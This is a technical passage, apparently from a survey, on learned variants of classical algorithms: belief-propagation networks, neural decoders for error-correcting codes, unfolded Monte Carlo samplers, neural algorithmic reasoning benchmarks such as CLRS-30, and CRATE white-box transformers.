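Kuck and colleagues also built a version for cases where speed and accuracy matter more than guarantees. It runs a fixed number of rounds, each of which can have its own weights, and then applies a final layer called BPNN-B. This layer feeds the whole history of the beliefs into two small neural networks and adds their outputs to estimate ln Z. Its weights can start at values that reproduce the Bethe approximation, but training can change them to any values.

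With BPNN-B, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be exact on trees or to stay below the true Z. If the message layers treat all nodes alike, renumbering the variables or factors still leaves the estimate unchanged, whatever the weights. Ordinary graph neural networks lack part of this symmetry because they ignore the order in which a factor lists its variables.

The extra freedom helped in a test on community detection, where the task was to identify which of two groups each member of a small network belonged to. The validation error in ln Z was 11.14 for belief propagation, 7.93 for a graph neural network and 4.15 for the design with BPNN-B.

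Kuck and colleagues then removed parts of belief propagation to see which ones mattered. A variant that lacked part of the symmetry had an error of 5.63. Letting nodes also send information straight back to its source raised the error to 8.43, slightly worse than the graph neural network's. On logic problems, sending information back raised the error from about 8 to 949 on one set of hard formulas but reduced it on two families of grid-network problems.

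The logic task was to count the solutions of a formula. This count equals Z if each clause becomes a factor worth 1 when satisfied and 0 otherwise. On one family of 105 formulas, the network produced each estimate within a second, with a validation error of 0.30 in the logarithm of the count. A conventional program, ApproxMC3, had an error of 0.07 but did not finish 12 of the formulas within 5,000 seconds. Unlike the network, ApproxMC3 has a guarantee that its answer is, with high probability, within a stated factor of the true count. On a harder family, the network's typical error corresponded to a factor of about 70.

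### Decoders and corrected messages

Most work on learned belief propagation concerns error-correcting codes. A code adds extra bits to a message so that certain groups of bits always contain an even number of 1s. Each of these rules, called a parity check, is a factor, and the receiver uses belief propagation to estimate whether each noisy bit was a 0 or a 1. Wi-Fi and 5G use codes of this kind with sparse graphs and mostly long loops, which belief propagation decodes very well. It does poorly on many shorter codes, whose graphs are denser and full of short loops.

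Decoders write messages as log-odds, so multiplying messages becomes adding them. The message from a bit to a parity check is the evidence from the channel plus the sum of the messages from the bit's other checks. Nachmani, Marciano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Methods for Improved Decoding of Linear Codes*, gave every term in these sums a learned weight. Training can then reduce the weights on messages from checks that sit in many short loops. With all the weights at 1, the network is ordinary belief propagation, so the best possible weights can't do worse than that, as *Learning to Decode Linear Codes Using Deep Learning* (2016) points out.

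Unlike H in BPNN-D, these weights can change the fixed points, so they can correct errors that BPNN-D cannot. At the round table, a weight of zero on both messages coming back to Ann gives her exactly 80% and brings Ben and Cara down to about 72%. The weights can also make a correct answer wrong. In the row of desks, where belief propagation was exact, halving the log-odds of the message to Ben lowers his probability from 65% to 58%.

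The decoder keeps a symmetry of belief propagation whatever its weights. On a channel that distorts 0s and 1s equally, its error rate does not depend on which valid message the sender chose. Nachmani and colleagues could therefore train on noisy copies of a single message, all zeros, even for a code with 2³⁶ valid messages. Their decoder gained up to 1.5 decibels over belief propagation, so it could reach the same error rate with up to about 30% less signal power. They also reported excellent performance from a version with one learned number, which sets how much of each old message to keep. That number plays the role of α in damping, so this decoder is about as easy to understand as a learned one can be.

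Garcia Satorras and Welling (2021), in *Neural Enhanced Belief Propagation on Factor Graphs*, allowed much larger changes. After every round of belief propagation, a graph neural network reads all the messages and returns a correction:

new message = s × (belief propagation's message) + u

Here s is a positive number and u is a list of positive numbers, both outputs of the learned network. If u is zero, the method reduces to belief propagation, because rescaling a message has no effect once the algorithm normalises it. The training loss includes a penalty on u, but u has no upper limit. For example, the message (7, 13) to Ben normalises to (0.35, 0.65). With s = 1 and u = (0.5, 0), it becomes (0.85, 0.65), which favours Ben not having a cold. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that the method keeps belief propagation's fixed points or its exactness on trees.

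Garcia Satorras and Welling had good reason to accept this, because belief propagation computes probabilities for the factor graph it is given, and that graph may be wrong. In their main test, they added bursts of interference to a radio channel that the standard decoder assumes has only Gaussian noise. The hybrid decoder made fewer errors than belief propagation when there were bursts, and nearly matched it when there were none.

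A second test, on 16-variable Ising models, gives a clearer view of the trade. The researchers added hidden interactions that were missing from the factor graph and measured how far each method's probabilities were from the true ones (zero is perfect):

| Method | No hidden interactions | Weak (0.2) | Medium (0.4) | Strong (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 0.0190 | 0.0711 | 0.2081 | 0.3121 |
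| Belief propagation with damping | 0.0055 | 0.0519 | 0.1318 | 0.1961 |
| Graph neural network alone | 0.0141 | 0.0570 | 0.1170 | 0.1659 |
| Hybrid | 0.0091 | 0.0509 | 0.1057 | 0.1697 |

When the factor graph is correct, the learned correction roughly halves the error of plain belief propagation, but simple damping does better. When the graph is badly wrong, the network does best without belief propagation's messages. The hybrid is useful between these extremes, when the graph is only somewhat wrong. Its corrections then have to supply what the graph leaves out, and a reader cannot check that part against the reference algorithm because nobody wrote it down.

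Later designs replace the message equations altogether. According to *Beam Search for Error-Correcting Codes via Conditional Diffusion* (2026), transformer decoders such as ECCT and CrossMPT keep the pattern of parity checks but replace the message updates with learned attention. In *Scalable Mamba-Based Message-Passing Neural Decoder for Error-Correcting Codes* (2026), the competing neural decoders have around 1.2 million parameters each. A reader can still see which bits and checks exchange information, but what they exchange is as opaque as in other networks. Other decoders still use edge weights, as in *Neural Belief-Matching Decoding for Topological Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026).

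Replacing an equation with a trained network can leave some guarantees in place. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Equivariant Neural Belief Propagation*, work with positions in space, such as those of atoms or robots. The sum in the factor equation then becomes an integral that is usually intractable, so they train a network to approximate it. The architecture ensures that rotating the input rotates the resulting beliefs in the same way, and in tests this held to about one part in ten million. Damping kept the method stable in every configuration they tried, including groups of 15 or more robots for which ordinary belief propagation diverged, but they offer no general proof that it converges.

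Another approach leaves belief propagation unchanged and puts the learned weights in the graph. In *Learning in Deep Factor Graphs with Gaussian Belief Propagation*, Nabarro, van der Wilk and Davison (2024) built factor graphs shaped like image-recognition networks and treated the weights as unknown variables. Training means running belief propagation with the images and labels as evidence, and prediction means running it again with the weights filled in. After a single pass through a set of handwritten digits, their model performed as well as a conventionally trained network that could revisit 6,000 stored examples. The algorithm is known, but the learned weights in the factors are no easier to interpret than those of the networks they imitate. The graph also has loops and nonlinear factors, so belief propagation on it comes without guarantees.

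### Unfolding a Monte Carlo sampler

Many posteriors, such as the distribution of sharp pictures that could have produced a blurred one, are too complicated to write as a table of beliefs, so Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from them. It moves between pictures in random steps designed so that, in the long run, it visits each picture in proportion to its posterior probability. The spread of the samples indicates which parts of the picture are uncertain.

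One common version, Langevin sampling, resembles gradient descent with noise:

new x = x + γ × (slope of ln P(x | y)) + √(2γ) × random noise

where y is the blurred picture and γ the step size. Without the noise, x would climb to a peak of the posterior and stay there.

In sampling, the posterior is a fixed point of a random step if applying the step to a draw from the posterior yields another draw from the posterior. The Langevin step satisfies this only approximately because its size is finite. The classic remedy is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which treats each step as a proposal and accepts or rejects it with a probability calculated from the target distribution. *Generalizing Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the rule works for almost any way of generating proposals. *A Neural Network MCMC sampler that maximizes Proposal Entropy* (2020) notes that earlier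 learned samplers relied on it for that reason. Training could change their proposals freely while the accept–reject step preserved the target distribution as a fixed point, much as the condition on H preserves fixed points in BPNN-D.

Spence, Liaudat and colleagues (2026), in *Deep unfolding of MCMC kernels*, dropped this safeguard in exchange for speed. They turned between 4 and 64 sampling steps into layers and trained them together. Their network for deblurring handwritten digits represents each picture by a hidden list z, most of whose entries should be near zero, and a learned matrix W that turns z into a picture. Each layer has two parts:

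1. It takes one Langevin step on z, towards values that fit the current picture and are sparse. The sparsity part uses the same soft threshold as ISTA.
2. It draws a new picture from a Gaussian distribution that combines the picture implied by z with the blurred measurement, using the known blur.

Training determines W and a sparsity level, which all the layers share, and a step size and noise level for each layer. The loss uses a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the samples from real pictures paired with the same measurements. Other terms keep the average sample close to the true picture and reward variety among the samples. The first quarter of the layers are a warm-up, and every later layer's output counts as a sample. The loss therefore applies to intermediate layers as well as the last one, which constrains them more than in a network trained only on its final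 output.

With 64 layers, the average of the unfolded sampler's samples scored 28.5 decibels on a standard measure of picture accuracy. An ordinary generative network scored 26.7, and a conventional sampler that took 10,000 steps scored 23.5, though it used a different model of what digits look like. The unfolded sampler took 1.9 milliseconds per sample, and the conventional one took 120.

Spence and colleagues also unfolded LATINO, a Langevin-type sampler, to reconstruct galaxies from radio-telescope data. Each of its eight layers adds noise to the current image, removes it with a large pre-trained denoising network, and adjusts the result to fit the measurements more closely. Training adjusts the noise and step sizes and adds about 300,000 weights to a denoiser that already has 88 million. Unfolding raised accuracy from 37.9 to 45.6 decibels. A slower method, IRIS, reached 49.0 but took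 about 700 times as long per sample. The test galaxies had been among the denoiser's pre-training images, which inflates the scores of all the methods that use it.

The paper's title calls these networks explainable, a description based mainly on the step that uses the measurements. Every layer includes the blur, or the telescope's response, as an explicit formula, so a user can replace it after training without changing the weights. An ordinary generative network has to learn this physics in its weights. When the researchers switched to a telescope pattern outside the training set, the unfolded sampler lost 0.1 decibels of accuracy, while a generative network lost 1.6. The advantage was less clear on digits with unfamiliar blurs. The average of the unfolded sampler's outputs lost less accuracy than the generative network's (1.4 decibels against 1.9), but its individual samples lost more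 (1.7 against 1.3).

The other half of each layer, the model of what pictures look like, is much harder to interpret. In the telescope network, this model is a denoiser with 88 million weights. Because there is no accept–reject step, nothing in the design ensures that the trained layers leave the true posterior unchanged. Spence and colleagues judged the samples by their accuracy, their variety and their distance from reference distributions. Those tests can show that the samples are good, but a network could pass them even if its layers were no longer valid sampling steps for any posterior. A more direct test would feed draws from an exactly known posterior into a single trained layer and check whether the outputs follow the same distribution.

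## Networks trained to execute textbook algorithms

In unfolding, a person writes down the update and training adjusts the numbers in it, whereas in neural algorithmic reasoning the network learns the update itself. Researchers run a classical algorithm, such as sorting or route-finding, on small inputs and record its intermediate states. They then train a network, usually a graph neural network, to reproduce these states one step at a time.

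An algorithm is correct on every input that meets its preconditions. But real data rarely comes in the required form, and Numeroso (2024), in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, points out that forcing it into that form can lose information. A neural network can take raw data but often fails on inputs unlike those it trained on. Researchers hope that a network that has learned an algorithm will have both strengths.

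### Encode, process, decode

Most of this work uses a design that Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, applied to classical graph algorithms. It has three parts, which run in a loop:

1. The encoder turns each node's current values, such as its distance from a starting point, into a vector.
2. The processor, a graph neural network, updates every node's vector using messages from its neighbours.
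3. The decoder reads the algorithm's next state, such as the revised distances, off the new vectors.

The decoded state and the processor's vectors then go back into the encoder for the next round. After each round, a small network estimates whether the algorithm has finished. The encoder and decoder are each a single linear map, so most of the computation has to happen in the processor. The processor uses the same weights in every round and can run on a graph of any size.

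The training targets are the final answer and the hints, which are the recorded states of the reference algorithm after each round. The loss therefore penalises a network that reaches the right answer through the wrong intermediate states.

### One round of Bellman–Ford

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest route from a starting point to every other node of a graph. Suppose roads connect a starting town S to three others: S–A is 2 km long, S–B is 6, A–B is 3 and B–C is 1. Each town i has a current distance x, which starts at 0 for S and infinity for the rest. In every round, all the towns update at once:

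new x(i) = min( x(i), the smallest x(j) + e(j,i) over i's neighbours j )

where e(j,i) is the length of the road from j to i.

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth round changes nothing, so these distances are a fixed point. The algorithm also records each town's predecessor, which is the stop before it on the best route found so far. B's predecessor changes from S to A in round 2 because the route through A is shorter than the direct road.

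One step of message passing in a graph neural network has the same form:

new h(i) = U( h(i), ⊕ of M(h(i), h(j), e(j,i)) over i's neighbours j )

M computes a message from each neighbour, ⊕ combines the messages into one, and U updates the node's vector h. The two formulas match term by term:

| Bellman–Ford | Message passing | Town B in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's distance x(j) | Neighbour's vector h(j) | S: 0, A: 2, C: ∞ |
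| x(j) + e(j,i) | Message M | 6, 5, ∞ |
| Smallest over neighbours | Aggregation ⊕ | 5 |
| Smaller of that and own distance | Update U | min(6, 5) = 5 |

If each vector holds one number, M adds, and ⊕ and U take minimums, the network is Bellman–Ford. Most graph networks aggregate with a maximum instead, but negating the messages before aggregation and the result afterward turns the maximum into a minimum. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) uses this trick in a network that can simulate the algorithm even though its only nonlinear operation is the maximum.

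The choice of aggregation greatly affects accuracy. Veličković and colleagues trained networks on 20-node graphs to execute Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search (which finds the nodes reachable from the start) together. On 100-node graphs, the network that aggregated with a maximum ended with the right predecessor for 89% of nodes, compared with 44% for the mean and 37% for the sum. Bellman–Ford needs the single best neighbour, and a mean or a sum mixes it with all the others.

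A network trained only on the final predecessors scored 96% on 20-node graphs, about as well as the one trained with intermediate targets, but only 79% on 100-node graphs. A network trained with Bellman–Ford's intermediate targets but without breadth-first search reached only 81% on the 100-node graphs, so most of the gain on these graphs came from learning the two algorithms together.

### Algorithmic alignment

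Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, argue that a network laid out like an algorithm needs fewer training examples to learn it, because less is left to learn. An ordinary network that receives the whole map as one long list has to learn Bellman–Ford's entire loop, while a graph network already contains the loop and only has to learn one addition and one minimum.

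Their definition makes this precise. Let C(f) be the number of examples a module needs to learn a function f to within an error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A network with n modules aligns with a task at level M if there are functions f₁, …, fₙ such that:

1. putting each fᵢ in place of the corresponding module makes the network compute the right answer, and
2. n × (the largest C(fᵢ)) is at most M.

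If a network has three modules and the hardest one needs 1,000 examples, M is 3,000. A small M means good alignment.

Xu and colleagues prove that about M examples are then enough to learn the whole task. The proof assumes that one trains the modules in order and gives each the correct output for its step. Ordinary training has no such labels, though hints come fairly close. Their experiments trained whole networks on final answers only, and the results still matched the predictions. Only graph networks with enough rounds learned a task that requires finding an optimal path. All the graph networks failed to learn to determine whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero, whereas a network modelled on exhaustive search succeeded.

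Alignment predicts that a task will be easier to learn, but not that the trained network will run the algorithm, because the definition only requires that suitable functions exist, and training may find others. A node's vector in these networks typically holds 32 or 128 numbers, while Bellman–Ford needs one distance. A network could in principle use the extra room to collect a map of the surrounding roads in its first rounds and work out the route in the last round. It would have the same layout and alignment score as a network that runs Bellman–Ford.

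One layout can also align with several algorithms. Breadth-first search, for example, amounts to Bellman–Ford on a graph whose edges all have the same length. The field's main benchmarks test networks on inputs larger than those in training. The theorem does not cover such inputs, because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

### CLRS-30 and SALSA-CLRS

CLRS-30 consists of 30 algorithms from *Introduction to Algorithms*, the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) chose them from 94 candidates, excluding those with numerical outputs, among others. For shortest paths, a network therefore outputs each node's predecessor instead of its distance. The tasks cover sorting, searching, greedy methods, dynamic programming, graphs, strings, geometry and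 one divide-and-conquer problem. The benchmark represents every input as a graph, so a list of five numbers becomes a graph with five nodes.

The standard training set has 1,000 recorded runs per algorithm on inputs of 16 nodes, and the test set uses inputs of 64 nodes. The score is micro-F1, which pools all the individual predictions before combining precision and recall. When each node has to point to one other node, micro-F1 equals the share of correct pointers.

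The hints follow the textbook's pseudocode but shorten it in places. Insertion sort, for example, places one more item at each step, turning [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] into [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], then [2, 4, 5, 3, 1], and so on. The textbook version finds each item's place by moving backwards through the list one position at a time. The benchmark skips this inner loop because a graph network can compare all the positions at once. A network that reproduced every hint would therefore match a partly parallel version of the textbook algorithm.

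CLRS-30 connects every node to every other and marks which connections are real, so memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *SALSA-CLRS*, kept only the real connections, which allowed them to train on graphs of up to 16 nodes and test on graphs of up to 1,600. Their benchmark has six tasks:

- breadth-first search
- depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up
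- Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm
- maximum spanning trees
- maximal independent sets, which are sets of unconnected nodes that cannot take another member
- eccentricity, the distance from a node to the one farthest from it

The three types of test graph are random graphs like those in training, "small-world" graphs, and flat Delaunay graphs, which look more like road maps. On breadth-first search, the best of three baseline networks got 99.2% of nodes right on random graphs with 1,600 nodes, but only 55.6% on Delaunay graphs of that size.

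Even the 99.2% is less impressive than it looks. Minder and colleagues also measured graph accuracy, which counts a graph as correct only if every node is, and by this measure the networks got almost all of the larger graphs wrong. If a network gets each node right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 85% of 16-node graphs completely right, but only about one in ten million 1,600-node graphs. To get half of the 1,600-node graphs completely right, it could make only about one error per 2,300 nodes. Real errors tend to cluster, which raises graph accuracy somewhat.

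For shortest paths, graph accuracy is often more relevant, because routes share roads. In the four-town example, suppose a network predicts the right predecessor for every town except B, where it predicts S instead of A. Its node accuracy is 75%, but anyone who follows its pointers to B or C takes a route that is 1 km too long.

The difference between the two measures matters even more for judging whether a network runs an algorithm. A correct algorithm makes no errors at any input size, so a steady 1% error rate shows that the network computes something else, at least on the inputs it gets wrong.

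### How the scores rose

The first CLRS-30 baselines did well on inputs of the training size but poorly on larger ones. A standard message-passing network scored over 90% on most tasks with 16 nodes, but averaged 45% across the benchmark with 64 nodes. The best baseline, a pointer graph network, averaged 51% at that larger size. It passes messages only along connections that the input or the hints mark as relevant.

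Later in 2022, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, raised the average to 74% with a network called Triplet-GMPNN. They made a long list of changes, most of which addressed a specific mismatch between the network and the task:

- The baselines had received the true hints half of the time in training, but had to rely on their own predictions in tests. Triplet-GMPNN uses its own predictions throughout.
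- Each node carries a number giving its position in the input. These numbers had been evenly spaced, so a network could learn the spacing of 16-node inputs. Ibarz and colleagues replaced them with random numbers in the same order, and also trained on a mix of sizes.
- Many algorithms change only a few nodes at a time, whereas a message-passing network rewrites all of them. A gate, closed by default, makes it easier to leave a node alone.
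- Some algorithms store values on pairs of nodes. Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest routes between all pairs, repeatedly checks whether going from i to j through some k is shorter. Triplet-GMPNN therefore computes messages for every group of three nodes.
- Sorting has to return every item exactly once, and earlier networks often failed to do so on long lists. A special decoder pushes the output towards a valid ordering.

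Ibarz and colleagues also trained a single processor on all 30 tasks, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. On average, it matched the networks that were each trained on one task. Its weights therefore do not correspond to any one algorithm.

Another change removed the history that networks carry from round to round. The processor usually receives its own old vectors along with the predicted hints. Bohde and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network should not need anything older than the current state, because each intermediate state of these algorithms determines the next (recounted by Mohsenvand, 2026, in *Attention at Absolute Zero*). Their ForgetNet rebuilds its vectors in every round from the input and the predicted hints. G-ForgetNet, a variant with a gate that can let some history back in, averaged 83%. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) has since proposed a mechanism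 by which carried history makes networks fail on larger graphs.

ForgetNet's design should also make a network easier to interpret, because only predicted hints pass between rounds, and each hint has a name. But if the network passes on a hint as a probability instead of a firm choice, the exact value could carry extra information.

Recent work has also improved the encoder. In *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) note that when a network fails, one cannot tell whether the processor made a mistake or the encoder had already lost the information it needed. They gave the encoder its own graph network and trained it to recover the current hints from its vectors. In a second version, they hid some of the hints and had the encoder infer them from the rest. For instance, it could infer that a node is marked grey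 if depth-first search has entered but not yet finished it. The first version raised the average score of a Triplet-GMPNN from 83.6% to 87.1%, and the second reached 88.4%. The last figure is slightly inflated because it uses whichever share of hidden hints gave the best results.

The starting point of 83.6% is almost ten points above the score that Ibarz and colleagues published for the same design, so differences of a few points between papers may not mean much.

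The largest recent gains came from networks that keep a vector for every pair of nodes and often train without hints. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) updates the vector for the pair (i, k) by combining those for (i, j) and (j, k) over every possible j. This resembles Floyd–Warshall, but the network learns how to combine the vectors and uses all the intermediate nodes at once, whereas Floyd–Warshall adds them one at a time. FloydNet averaged 96.6%. Unlimited fresh training data contributed to this result, raising the score on one string-matching task from 27% to 99%.

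Removing the hints improved FloydNet's results on most tasks. One possible reason is that hints commit a network to one way of solving the problem, which may suit a computer that handles one item at a time better than a network that handles all items at once. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because the networks also differed in depth. Predicting hints takes memory, so Yu and colleagues gave the networks with hints 8 layers and the others between 32 and 80. Hints still helped on six tasks, including depth-first search.

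In November 2026, Mohsenvand reported the highest averages so far. Mohsenvand's design also works on pairs and trains only on answers. Half of its channels count the intermediate nodes that pass two learned tests, then compare two counts and output only which is larger or whether they are equal. It averaged 97.0% with one network per task and 97.2% with a single network for all 30 tasks. Combining different versions for different tasks gives 98.0%, but some of those versions were chosen after the results were known. With the choices as first registered, the average is 94.8%.

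| Network | Year | Average on CLRS-30 | Hints in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message-passing baseline | 2022 | 45.0% | Yes |
| Pointer graph network | 2022 | 50.8% | Yes |
| Triplet-GMPNN | 2022 | 74.1% | Yes |
| G-ForgetNet | 2024 | 82.9% | Yes |
| Triplet-GMPNN with richer encoder | 2026 | 88.4% | Yes |
| FloydNet | 2026 | 96.6% | On 10 of 30 tasks |
| Mohsenvand's single network | 2026 | 97.2% | No |

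These scores measure how well the networks solve the tasks, and even the best scores are weak evidence of which algorithm a network has learned. CLRS-30 includes insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort, which all return the same sorted list. Only the hints distinguish them, so training on answers alone does not push a network toward quicksort in particular. The official Bellman–Ford test is also easy, since its routes are only four to seven roads long and networks can fail on longer ones.

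### Learning the update instead of writing it down

With LISTA, an examiner can measure how far training has moved the network from ISTA by comparing W2 with I − W1A. A trained processor has no such formula. The reference algorithm enters training only through the hints, or only through the answers if the designers drop the hints.

The unrolled design most similar to a neural algorithmic reasoner is DeepSIC, the radio receiver that puts a small neural network inside each round and can train it on that round's correct output. A neural algorithmic reasoner uses the same learned network in every round, so it can run for more rounds on a larger input, while most unrolled networks have a fixed number of layers. It also suits algorithms like quicksort, which have no step sizes or thresholds to tune.

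An examiner can still decode the hints after each round and compare them with a recorded run of the algorithm. A mismatch shows that the network has departed from the algorithm, but a match is harder to interpret because it covers only the inputs tested and does not show how the processor got from one state to the next. Yu and colleagues found that FloydNet's layers tracked the intermediate states of a textbook method for finding the part of a list with the largest sum, but caution that this does not establish faithful execution.

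Veličković and colleagues note that networks trained on hints usually do not predict them perfectly and depart from the target algorithm in subtle ways. Some newer designs restrict each node to a finite set of states, and *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports that one of them performs perfectly on several graph algorithms with inputs outside its training distribution.

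## Transformers derived from an explicit objective

The networks described so far each suit a narrow class of problems, such as recovering sparse signals or decoding noisy codewords. Language models and most other general-purpose AI systems use a different architecture, the transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are roughly words in a text or small square patches in an image, and represents each token by a vector. In each layer, an attention step gives every token a weighted mix of the tokens' vectors, and then a small neural network called a feed-forward block processes each token separately.

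Engineers arrived at the transformer's design largely by experiment, so it has no reference algorithm. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues tried to supply one in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). They defined an objective for good token vectors, unrolled an algorithm for optimising it, and got layers that look much like a transformer's. They call the resulting network CRATE and describe it as "fully mathematically interpretable".

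### Sparse rate reduction

Let Z be a matrix with one column for each token. CRATE's layers should increase the sparse rate reduction:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) estimates how many bits it takes to record all the tokens to a given precision. Its formula is ½ log det(I + cZᵀZ), where c depends on the precision and the size of Z. R(Z) is large when the tokens point in many different directions.

Rᶜ(Z) is the cost of recording the tokens piece by piece. It projects them onto K low-dimensional subspaces, such as lines or planes through the origin, and adds up the bits for each:

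Rᶜ(Z) = R(U₁ᵀZ) + … + R(U_KᵀZ)

The columns of Uₖ are perpendicular directions that span subspace k. The last term, ‖Z‖₀, counts the nonzero entries of Z. The objective therefore favours tokens that differ from one another overall, lie close to a few simple subspaces, and have few nonzero entries.

In a small example, two tokens are unit vectors in a plane, the two axes are the subspaces, and the scale factors are 1. If both tokens point along the diagonal between the axes, Rᶜ is 1 bit and the tokens have four nonzero entries in total. If both lie along the first axis, Rᶜ falls to 0.79 bits and only two entries are nonzero. R is 0.79 bits in both cases, so moving the tokens onto the axis improves the objective.

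### From the objective to a layer

Each CRATE layer takes one step to reduce Rᶜ and then one step on the other two terms. The exact gradient of Rᶜ requires inverting a matrix for every subspace, which is too slow, so Yu and colleagues simplify it:

1. They replace the inverse (I + M)⁻¹ with I − M, where M contains the similarities between tokens within a subspace. This is accurate only when M is small.
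2. They pass the similarities through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The reason is heuristic: each token should draw mainly on tokens from its own group.
3. The I in step 1 now contributes only a uniform shrinking of all the tokens, provided the subspaces together cover the whole space. The final layer leaves this shrinking out.

Apart from a scale factor, the result is

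new Z = Z + the sum over k of Uₖ(UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

This is a form of attention. An ordinary transformer learns separate matrices for comparing tokens and for choosing what passes between them, whereas CRATE uses Uₖ for both. The code also replaces the Uₖ on the left with a separate learned matrix W, which makes training much faster, according to Yu, Buchanan and colleagues' longer version of the paper (2023). W can then differ from the value the derivation gives, much as a free W2 can in LISTA, but here there is no theorem that W must move back towards that value.

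The second step should increase R(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀. R has an expensive gradient too, so the researchers introduce a learned square matrix D, called a dictionary, and assume that its columns are nearly perpendicular. Rewriting the tokens in terms of those columns then hardly changes R, which drops out of the problem. What remains is to describe each token using few columns of D. This is sparse recovery again, and the layer takes one ISTA step on it, starting from the tokens themselves:

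new Z = ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, serves as soft thresholding here because Yu and colleagues also require the entries to be non-negative. This step replaces the feed-forward block. They acknowledge that the step's connection to the original objective is heuristic. Their more rigorous derivation leads to a similar step, but it assumes that all the tokens are perpendicular to one another.

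Training adjusts U, W and D in every layer to minimise an ordinary loss, such as classification error. The sparse rate reduction shaped only the network's layout and is not part of this loss. Each layer also has its own subspaces and dictionary, so successive layers take steps on different versions of the objective.

### Measurements on trained networks

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They measured Rᶜ after each attention step and the share of nonzero entries after each ISTA step, averaged over 1,000 images. Both fell with depth in most layers. The share of nonzero entries rose in the last layer, which the researchers attribute to the classifier that follows it. Untrained networks reduced the two quantities much less.

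This is evidence from inside the network, which most architectures can't provide, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the attention step. Rᶜ depends on the subspaces, which change from layer to layer, so a lower value in layer 6 than in layer 5 could come from layer 6's attention step, from the ISTA step before it, or from subspaces that fit the tokens better. The measurements also leave out R.

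CRATE was less accurate than ordinary vision transformers (ViTs) trained in the same way:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% |

CRATE trails ViT by 1.6 points at about 22 million parameters and by almost 5 points at about 6 million. CRATE-Large has more than 13 times as many parameters as ViT-Tiny and still scores slightly lower. After further training on four smaller datasets, CRATE-Base and ViT-Small scored within about half a point of each other on three of them, but CRATE-Base was over 3 points behind on the one made up of pet pictures.

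The accuracy hardly depended on λ, which sets how strongly a layer should favour sparse tokens. Raising λ from 0.02 to 0.5 lowered CRATE-Base's accuracy from 70.8% to 70.5%.

### Larger versions and language models

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected that the ISTA step was holding CRATE back, since an ordinary feed-forward block has eight times as many parameters. Their version, CRATE-α, makes three changes, which together raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.5% to 76.5% in a matched test:

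- The dictionary has four times as many columns. Two ISTA steps, starting from zero, find a sparse code A for each token, and DA becomes the new token (+5.3 points).
- A second learned matrix, D̂, replaces D in turning the code back into a token (+2.0 points).
- The layer adds the result to the old token instead of replacing it (+0.7 points).

These changes make the block similar to an ordinary feed-forward block. The first ISTA step from zero is ReLU(ηDᵀZ − ηλ), a standard hidden layer, and D̂ acts as a standard output layer. The main remaining difference is the second ISTA step, which uses D again to correct the code. Yang and colleagues maintain that CRATE-α is still mathematically interpretable, but the original rationale now applies to less of it. D̂A can be any linear function of the code, whereas DA approximates the input token. The tokens passed to the next layer also no longer have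 to be sparse.

With smaller image patches and pre-training on a larger dataset, CRATE-α reached 83.2% accuracy at Base size and 85.1% at Large. An even larger version, trained on image-caption pairs, correctly identified 72.3% of ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels, but a standard vision transformer of the same size did better.

The longer CRATE paper also ran a GPT-2-style test of language modeling, which Yang and colleagues repeated with CRATE-α. Their 120-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.14 on held-out web text, compared with 2.85 for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. At these losses, CRATE-α was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely options, and GPT-2 among 17. CRATE-α had completed only 55% of its planned training, which may account for some of the difference. Both models are tiny compared with today's systems, so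 the test provides little evidence of how a white-box language model would perform at that scale.

### A test of the attention step

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, tested whether the attention step lowers Rᶜ, as it was derived to do. They stacked 12 attention steps with random subspaces, left out the ISTA steps, and fed in 196 random tokens. They compared Rᶜ before and after each step using the same subspaces, and found that it rose every time.

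The cause is the shrinking that the final layer leaves out. Suppose there is one token, whose component in a one-dimensional subspace is 0.5. With a scale factor of 1, its contribution to Rᶜ is ½ ln(1 + 0.5²), which gets smaller as the component moves towards zero. With a step size of 0.5, each simplification changes the result as follows:

| Version of the step | New component |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.30 |
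| Inverse replaced | 0.31 |
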